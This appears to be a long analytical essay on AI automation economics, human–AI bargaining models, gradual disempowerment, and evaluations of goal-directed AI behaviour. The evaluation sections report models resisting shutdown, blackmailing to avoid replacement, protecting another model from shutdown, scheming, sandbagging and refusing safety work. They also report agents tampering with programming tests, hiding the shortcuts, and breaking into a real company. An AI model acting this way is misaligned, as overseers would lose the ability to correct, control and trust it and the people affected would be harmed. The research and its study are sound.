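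Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society keeps for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. This is probably the closest any of these economic models comes to a deliberate middle path. However, they find that slowing automation to protect wages means giving up a growing share of output. This path also depends on voters and customers continuing to insist on a person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks they will, because people care about other people.

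### Paid what the computing would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens after AI can do all valuable work, if computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which growth doesn't depend on. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary.

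He finds that AI eventually does all bottleneck work, despite comparative advantage. In the hospital, the AI could make a thousand times more diagnoses as computing grows, but the doctors could not write a thousand times more letters. Because the letters would delay everything else, the hospital would assign some computing to them too. After that, a doctor's letter is worth only the computing it saves.

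If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Q is the amount of computing and A is what each unit produces. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing needed to do one such person's work. Each person earns A × CEU(s), the value of the computing that would replace them. Wages stay above zero because that computing has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as Q grows.

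Labour's share of income could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together do about 10²¹. If replacing one person took 10¹⁷ operations a second, replacing eight billion would take 8 × 10²⁶, or 800,000 times today's computing. Computing would have to double about twenty times before labour's share fell to a half, and after another hundredfold increase the share would be about 1%. Better algorithms could make this happen much sooner by doing a person's work with much less computing than a brain uses.

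People can still do supplementary work, but their pay for it does not rise. Some of this work stays with them because they already do it so cheaply that replacing them with AI is not worthwhile.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that would raise total output, a competitive economy would already have arranged it, so their wages with AI must be at least as high as before. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that even a vastly superior AI would trade with people because its time is valuable.

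The argument for the AI-free zone holds only if land and other resources are plentiful, since the zone would have to compete with AI for them. It also compares the end state with an economy that has no computing, but Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that workers start from today's partial automation. In the table, with three units of machinery, the wage is 1 both with no automation and with full automation, but 2.25 in between. Workers could therefore lose more than half their pay and still be no worse off than before automation began.

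Thompson and colleagues also doubt that the end state is near, or that it would be complete. They argue that computing could never replace athletes, for example, because spectators value human struggle. They also note that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018. They cite research on computer vision which found that human labour would stay cheaper for decades at many tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. That finding may not apply to general models, whose development cost can be spread over far more tasks.

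The transition could be difficult even if the outcome is acceptable. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if computing power is what limits automation, because firms automate each task only when they can afford to. If algorithms are the limit, a breakthrough can let firms automate a worker's last protected task, and her pay drops at once.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

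*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats lost wages as only part of the danger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. But a government also needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have to keep enough people alive and cooperative. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

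If AI replaces workers, income moves to whoever owns the AI, and households have less to spend. A firm that keeps its workers loses business to one that replaces them. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to correct the problem.

Expectations can speed this up. Suppose a hospital stops training junior doctors because it thinks AI will soon do their work. Ten years later it has no experienced doctors and has to use AI, even if the AI is worse than expected.

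Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but no longer decide what goals the economy serves. In their worse outcome, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs, much as in Smith's exception. Neither outcome requires AI to seek power, so most of this could happen even if AI systems remained obedient tools.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence would organise and fight back, perhaps early, because people act on what they expect. For example, if enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause political upheaval before the AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

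Jedlička is right that a society rarely slides towards disaster without opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the slide, and they argue that the same process weakens the tools people would use to resist. Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he describes his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic. His reply is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment is the default, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen.

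A forum post, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, asks instead whether handing decisions to AI would be so bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might give them more real control over events. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. Much depends on whose aims the AI shares, since a government AI that served only the president would greatly help a dictator. A society that handed its important decisions to AI would have left the middle path, even if it was happy with the result.

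### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni asks whether people and AI would go on benefiting each other as AI became more capable. His model treats them as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Five other quantities matter most:

- κ is the AI's capability, or how much it produces from each unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, or the fraction of that productivity it would keep without people. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
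- x̄ is the share people must receive to keep supplying their labour, institutions and infrastructure.
- s is how productive resources are in people's hands, compared with 1 before AI.
- x_h is the share that would give people their pre-AI standard of living.

People's wellbeing from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, they had everything (x = 1), and s was 1. They are as well off now as they were then if sx = 1, so the share they need is x_h = 1/s.

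An AI that doesn't care about people produces κθ if it works alone with all the resources. If it leaves people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from cooperating only when x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only when x is more than x_h. A share that benefits both exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If s = 5 and x̄ = 0.3, people need a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, but three tenths to go on contributing. Exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.7. At θ = 0.5, both sides benefit if people's share is between 0.3 and 0.5. At θ = 0.8, the AI does better working alone than leaving people three tenths.

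Capability, κ, cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from cooperating but also produces more alone. Greater capability therefore ends the exchange only if it also makes the AI more independent of people. Comparative advantage implies that people add something, so θ is below 1, but that doesn't guarantee the exchange. In this example, people must add more than 30% of what the AI could produce.

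Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because bargaining protects only what each side would have if talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI. In the example, the AI must leave them three tenths to keep them working, so they do well even against a very strong bargainer. In Mohseni's own figures, s = 3 and x̄ = 0.05, so people need a third to match their old standard, but the AI can keep them working for a twentieth. If failed talks would leave them with half their old wellbeing, a strong enough AI could push them down to that half, even if it depended on them completely. People who need less to keep working therefore have a weaker bargaining position.

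Competition among AIs for human help could raise the human share as high as 1 − θ, which falls to zero once the AIs are independent. But groups of people offering the same help would undercut one another until each got only what it would have without a deal. Bargaining power would belong to whoever controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, such as chips. That could be a small elite, leaving everyone else dependent on how the elite treated them.

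### After the AI stops needing people

At θ = 1, an uncaring AI loses by leaving people anything. People can keep their old standard only if γ > x_h, where γ is the damage they can do when talks fail, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. With s = 5, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of that output. A strike or blockade that destroys 30 units of output is enough if the AI could produce 100 units, but not if it could produce 1,000.

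Otherwise people need the AI to care about them. Let α be the weight it gives to their wellbeing, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to its own goal. At θ = 1, Mohseni shows that α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b)

where b is people's pre-AI wellbeing, about 0.63. With x_h = 0.2, the AI must give them a weight of at least 0.76 when κ = 10, and 0.97 when κ = 100. The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff, but for any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows.

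Before independence, an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt its development even when continuing could have benefited both sides. If they halt any AI that looks too capable, even an AI that cares about them has a reason to deliberately do badly on tests.

Caring AIs could also lose out to selfish ones. If AIs that keep more resources spread faster, one that leaves people a fifth of its resources will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless the selfish AI expects to lose at least a fifth in penalties. Monitors who catch half the selfish AIs and take half the resources of those they catch impose an average penalty of 25%, which is enough. If they catch only a third, the average penalty is about 17%, and the selfish AIs spread faster.

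### What the results rest on

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that greater capability makes AI more independent and makes people's threats matter less. If people keep finding new tasks that AI can't do, as in the task model, θ might never get close to 1. He also assumes that one side can gain resources only if the other loses them. He accepts that an AI that no longer needed people could still leave them no worse off if it could get all it wanted without taking anything from them.

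The requirement of nearly perfect care also assumes that the AI's demand for resources is unlimited. Mohseni tested thousands of other cases, in which the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability, and none required α to reach 0.9. The condition on θ doesn't depend on this assumption or on any particular theory of how the two sides bargain. It is the most robust part of the model, but it specifies only when a good deal is possible.

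The economic models depend even more heavily on whether automation is complete. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising if enough hard tasks remain for people, while Restrepo assumes that none will. Nobody has shown whether such tasks will remain in real work. As of 2026, people still have an edge in research judgement, but that doesn't show the edge is permanent.

The model also has to change if the AI remains a tool, because a system without goals has nothing to bargain for. Mohseni says the other party is then whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. A hospital's owners would bargain with its doctors and patients, using the diagnostic system as their alternative to hiring.

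That is better for everyone else in at least one way, because the owners live under laws and a government can impose penalties that grow with their output. A 25% tax on AI profits takes the same share however capable the system becomes, unlike a strike with a fixed cost. But this works only while the government answers to people who no longer supply most of its revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would.

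## Tests and incidents: do today's assistants pursue goals?

Experiments can help show whether AI systems have goals of their own. Researchers have given language models tasks to finish, choices to make and chances to misbehave. The results are easy to misread because the same behaviour can have very different causes.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is halfway through a batch of scans when a technician tries to switch it off, and it disables the off-switch. It may be imitating a character, since human writing is full of people and fictional machines that fight to survive. Or training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, which it can't do once it is off. The most worrying explanation is that it has a stable goal, such as staying switched on, which it keeps in every conversation, whatever its task.

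Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the situation. If the behaviour comes from imitation, it should change when the prompt gives the model a different role. If it comes from being rewarded for success, it should stop when there is no task to finish, or when the instructions make stopping part of the task. If it comes from a stable goal, it should persist through all these changes. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to prevent goals that come from imitation or reward.

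### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models make full use of their abilities when someone gives them a goal. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose choosing at random produces a tower 15 cm high, a model builds one of 16.5 cm, and its abilities would have allowed 17 cm. The model scores 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

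The models worked in a text world with three to five blocks. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an imprecise measuring tool that was available without limit. As a control, the researchers tested how well each model could measure a block when that was its only task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task.

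Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Most models scored below the maximum, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so effort seems to depend partly on the model and not just on the prompt.

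The models tested date from early 2025, and companies have since trained agents to persist for much longer. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to give short answers might measure carelessly for that reason, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no other goals.

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent did well on tasks that required an intermediate goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. An agent with a firm goal should be harder to distract.

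### Preferences that don't motivate

A model might also have goals that nobody gave it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that best fitted the model's choices:

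P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap in utility into a probability. It gives 50% when the two averages are equal and about 84% when the gap equals the square root.

The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

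Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't refute this result, because these utilities are about events in the world and also predict choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. But a model gives up nothing by answering "A" or "B", so its choices may not show which outcomes it would work to bring about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested that directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back for checking. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other.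 A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| First version | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Money for a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

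The 51.2% is no different from chance. The plea for effort, which served as a control, shows that the models could write better and that the judges could recognise it. Yet the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake. The effect of "world-class" fits imitation, since a model told that it is an expert writes more like one. The drop for harmful causes looks more like a motive, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

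Their result is strong evidence against treating questionnaire answers as a list of goals, but it doesn't show that the preferences are harmless. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether a model's preferences affect its behaviour when nobody tells it to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the study found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This matters for an assistant that only gives advice, because a diagnostic system that favoured one drug company might recommend that company's products more often without working harder on its behalf.

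The rankings may also be consistent partly because of the questionnaire. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies models' choices between real tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes. It cites another study that found only moderate consistency in the preferences models reveal through their actions.

A model's preferences may belong to the character it is playing rather than to the model itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examined the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and found a pattern that predicts which task the model will choose. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme, the pattern found in the ordinary assistant also predicts the choices of an "evil" persona with opposite preferences. These models therefore seem to have an internal mechanism for preferences, but the role seems to determine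 much of what they prefer. That supports the view that they imitate characters rather than pursue a single stable goal. Still, most customers only use the ordinary assistant, and its preferences could be steady enough to matter.

### The off-switch

Shutdown is the classic test for an instrumental goal. The best-known experiments come from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up, in which a model works on a series of maths problems and is told partway through to shut itself down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, occasionally even after being explicitly told not to.

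Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and analysed the model's written reasoning. The model had treated the maths problems as its main goal and was misguidedly trying to finish them. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model stopped resisting. We would expect this result from a model trained with rewards for success, but not from one with a stable goal of survival.

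The model avoided shutdown because shutdown would have stopped it from finishing its task, which is how an instrumental goal is supposed to arise. The clearer prompt removed that conflict only in this case, so the result offers limited reassurance. A hospital can write that the off-switch takes priority over the scans, but it can't list in advance every order that should take priority over a task.

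*SchemeArena* (2026) tested how much scheming, which broadly means pursuing an aim covertly, depends on the goal in the prompt. It separately varied whether agents had an explicit long-term goal and whether they were under pressure to achieve it. With a long-term goal, agents schemed between 74% and 81% of the time for all four models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without one, the rate was roughly 22% to 32%. Most of the scheming therefore depended on a goal that came from the person writing the prompt. But the lower rates are still high for agents without such a goal, and could reflect either a real tendency to scheme or graders who count ordinary mistakes as scheming.

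One recent result is harder to attribute to the model's instructions. Researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. In Google DeepMind's tests of models protecting themselves, by contrast, sabotage fell to almost nothing when the prompts left out such language, which businesses rarely use.

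Reward for finishing a task doesn't obviously explain why a model would protect another model. In a second article in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human data, since people often protect those they care about. They also suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If a model kept that aversion in every role, it would be close to a stable goal, and it would make it harder to use one AI to help switch off another. The obvious next test is to give the model the role of an indifferent machine and see whether it still protects the other model.

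### Blackmail at an invented company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models played assistants at fictional companies. In the most famous scenario, a model learned from emails that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the employee. Warnings in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the only pressure was the threat of being replaced, with no conflict over their task. That is better evidence of self-preservation than the maths test, because unfinished work can't fully explain it.

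Imitation can explain the behavior, though, because a threatened character who discovers a guilty secret is a familiar plot. Summerfield and colleagues also note that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would in a real office.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the scenarios with newer models, which behaved better. Every model refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. They mostly refused to blackmail too, though some answers hit the length limit while apparently heading towards a refusal. The study calls for harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic's experiment was widely reported, so newer models may have learned not to blackmail anyone, or may only have learned how to respond to this scenario.

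Souly, Kirk and colleagues used a more ordinary setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four leading models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. They confirmed no sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to engage with safety-related work, which is a nuisance, but a person can see a refusal and overrule it or use another model.

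### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, think that research on scheming has repeated the mistakes of research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Psychologists taught apes sign language, and some believed that the animals had learned to talk. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

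The critics say AI research relies on anecdotes, lacks controls, doesn't define what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms that assume human motives. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It cites the story as a sign that models take initiative. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website where the model could find a worker and browsed it for the model.

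The critics' case for controls is even stronger. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which could simply be obedience. A model that gets two conflicting orders may also waver between them. People call this self-preservation when one of the orders is to shut down, but nobody would be alarmed if the orders were about which dessert to recommend. The critics compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray his friends on stage is little evidence of how he treats them at home.

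The critics concede that AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do, so researchers sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. They also concede that an anecdote can show that something is possible. But they insist that only repeated tests can show how likely it is, and that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence. They are right about what researchers should believe, but a government may reasonably take precautions against a disaster that it thinks unlikely.

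One of their answers is less convincing. To the objection that models able to scheme are dangerous even without any tendency to do so, they reply that this is a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true for a careful owner, but millions of people write prompts for these models, and in *SchemeArena* a single long-term goal was enough to raise the rate of scheming to about three in four. An agent with access to a company's accounts can do damage even if it is only playing a part.

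Later experiments included many of the controls critics wanted, and on the whole they weakened the evidence that assistants have stable goals. But the harmful behaviour is now much harder to dismiss as a few odd transcripts, because researchers can switch much of it on and off.

### When agents exceed their instructions

Agents sometimes break rules to succeed even without an invented scenario. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests. The If Anyone Builds It supplement adds that some users caught it hiding such shortcuts in other files. The users had not asked for the shortcuts, and a likely cause is that training rewarded the model for passing tests.

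A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This is the best evidence so far that agents trained on tasks can pursue success well beyond what anyone intended. No researcher designed the situation to tempt the agents into a break-in, and the target was a real company. In METR's account, the agents were interested in the scoring. That motive fits training that rewards success better than it fits a wish for survival or power, because the scoring measures how well they do on the task. But this is one incident without a control group, and METR relied partly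 on the agents' written reasoning, which Summerfield and colleagues warn may not fully reflect what produced the behaviour.

The incident also shows that an agent can do serious harm without a stable goal. An agent pursuing only a good score today may take over a computer to get it, and this harms the computer's owner just as much if the agent has no goal tomorrow. The agents also didn't need a shared long-term plan to act together. Having the same kind of training and working under the same test may have been enough.

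Other records suggest the problem is wider than one evaluation. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. That is often enough to need attention, but the count doesn't explain why agents overstep, and other tasks could give a very different rate. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release it, so the decision is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, since an agent could exceed its scope by misreading the limits or by doing extra work it thought was helpful.

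For the middle path, the cause matters less than who ends up making the decision. A hospital that authorises an agent only to book scans has left prescribing to a doctor. If the agent also prescribes, it has taken over the doctor's decision, even if its only goal was to complete the case.

### Assistants that only answer

None of these incidents involved an assistant that only answers questions. This partly supports tool AI, because a system that can't send commands can't break into anything. But it is weak evidence about whether such an assistant has goals, since the same model may be used in both the assistant and the agents, and the assistant has had no opportunity to do what the agents did.

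In a conversation, an assistant can influence people through its answers. Bengio and colleagues describe flattery as an existing form of misalignment that can hurt vulnerable users by confirming dangerous beliefs. Training that rewards success explains flattery well, because success in a conversation means the rater's approval. An assistant could therefore steer people for the same reason that a coding agent cheats on a test, without having any goal that lasts beyond the reply.

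Steering is also harder to detect than a break-in, because a slanted diagnosis looks like an honest difference of opinion, while an agent that enters another company's computers leaves records and a victim with reason to complain. To detect steering, researchers would have to compare many answers. For example, they could give the hospital's adviser the same case twice, changing only whether the hospital would lose money if the patient were readmitted. If the adviser ranked the diagnoses differently, it would be responding to something other than the patient's health. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with different roles, instructions and kinds of advice to find out whether the adviser had a stable goal.

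## Experiments on people working with AI

A doctor can protect patients from a biased AI diagnosis only if she notices the bias. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people working alone with people working with AI, and some also measure the AI alone. Fewer trials test whether people stay good at a task after AI has helped them with it. Both kinds of study are relevant to the claim that people are still needed.

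### When a second judge helps

Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same 100 scans and decide whether each shows a tumour. The doctor is right on 80 and the AI on 90. Whether they do better together depends on which scans each gets wrong.

If the AI's ten mistakes are all among the doctor's twenty, she can't correct any of them, and the hospital can't do better than 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, she is right on eight of the ten scans that the AI gets wrong:

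| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

Someone who always knew whom to trust would now get 98 scans right. But the doctor and the AI disagree on 26 scans, and the AI is right on 18 of those. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give 85 correct scans, which is worse than using the AI alone.

Let h be the share of the eight useful corrections that the doctor makes, and f the share of the 18 harmful ones. The number of correct scans is

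90 + 8h − 18f

If she makes half of the useful corrections and a tenth of the harmful ones, the total is 92.2. If she instead makes a quarter of the harmful ones, the total falls to 89.5, and the hospital would do better without her.

A more accurate AI is harder for her to improve on. If it were right on 99% of scans and its mistakes were still unrelated to hers, she would have the chance to correct 0.8 scans in every hundred and to spoil 19.8. To help at all, she would have to be about 25 times as likely to overrule the AI when she was right as when she was wrong.

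### Most pairs do worse than the better partner

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary. On this scale, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.64, a fairly large effect. But they scored 0.23 lower on average than whichever partner was better alone.

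| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from those tasks. There is much clearer evidence that results differed depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

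One team in the review had people identify birds in pictures and spot fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is lower than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed.

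This result is discouraging for the middle path. As AI improves, it will be the better partner on more tasks, and on those tasks giving a person the final say tends to lower accuracy. Still, when AI was the stronger partner in the review, pairs did worse than the AI alone but better than people alone, by 0.74. A hospital that buys a better system will therefore probably get better diagnoses, even if its doctors overrule the system too often. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", suggests that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which the review doesn't support. Its complaint that the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when she can step in, or whether her intervention has any effect is more convincing.

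The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the review for generative AI, which includes chat assistants. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked only about 30 papers themselves at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding eight outliers. Almost none of the studies appeared in the earlier review, so the shortfall is probably not limited to one generation of AI.

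### Corrections that people could still make

People may still improve results if a hospital uses them only where the AI is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people recruited online to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the people's majority vote.

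The AI also gave a confidence score for each answer. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people added about 11 points on only 15% of the sentences. But it shows that ordinary people can improve on a stronger AI's results when something identifies the answers it is likely to get wrong.

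This method would miss errors the AI makes confidently. If the hospital's adviser had learned to favour one treatment, it might recommend that treatment with high confidence, and the doctor would never see those cases.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to overseeing AI, such as spotting deception by a model or danger in an agent's plans. On 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model instead of people would have left less to gain, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more. This is a good argument for having people help check AI even when they are no more accurate than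 it is.

Nobody has yet built such a chooser. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, choosing tasks on which AI did fairly badly to leave room for people to help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better partner alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right and AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and that simply combining their answers gained 0.4 points over AI alone.

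### Help that makes people agree

A hospital could instead show the doctor the AI's work before she decides. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues measured this by showing groups of people different parts of the AI fact-checker's work. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found. This group scored 79.3% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people, and did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

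Combining this group's method with the AI's own confident answers gave 91.3% accuracy, the best in the study. Practice may explain some of that improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, people's unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and seeing the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult ones. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made them less accurate. Leaving the low-confidence sentences to people still worked. A hospital would therefore have to keep retesting its screens as its doctors improved.

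Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Unaided groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. That fell to 20.6% when people first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also made fewer mistakes where Sonnet was right. The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. But a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss it if its doctors started catching little more than half as many of the system's mistakes as before.

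### Learning with the answer at hand

Deskilling is losing the ability to do or check a task after relying on a machine for it. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly give some people AI and then test everyone without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people worked on fraction problems, some of them with a chat assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

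That estimate of the gap was probably too high. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the assistant helped some weak participants meet that cutoff. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

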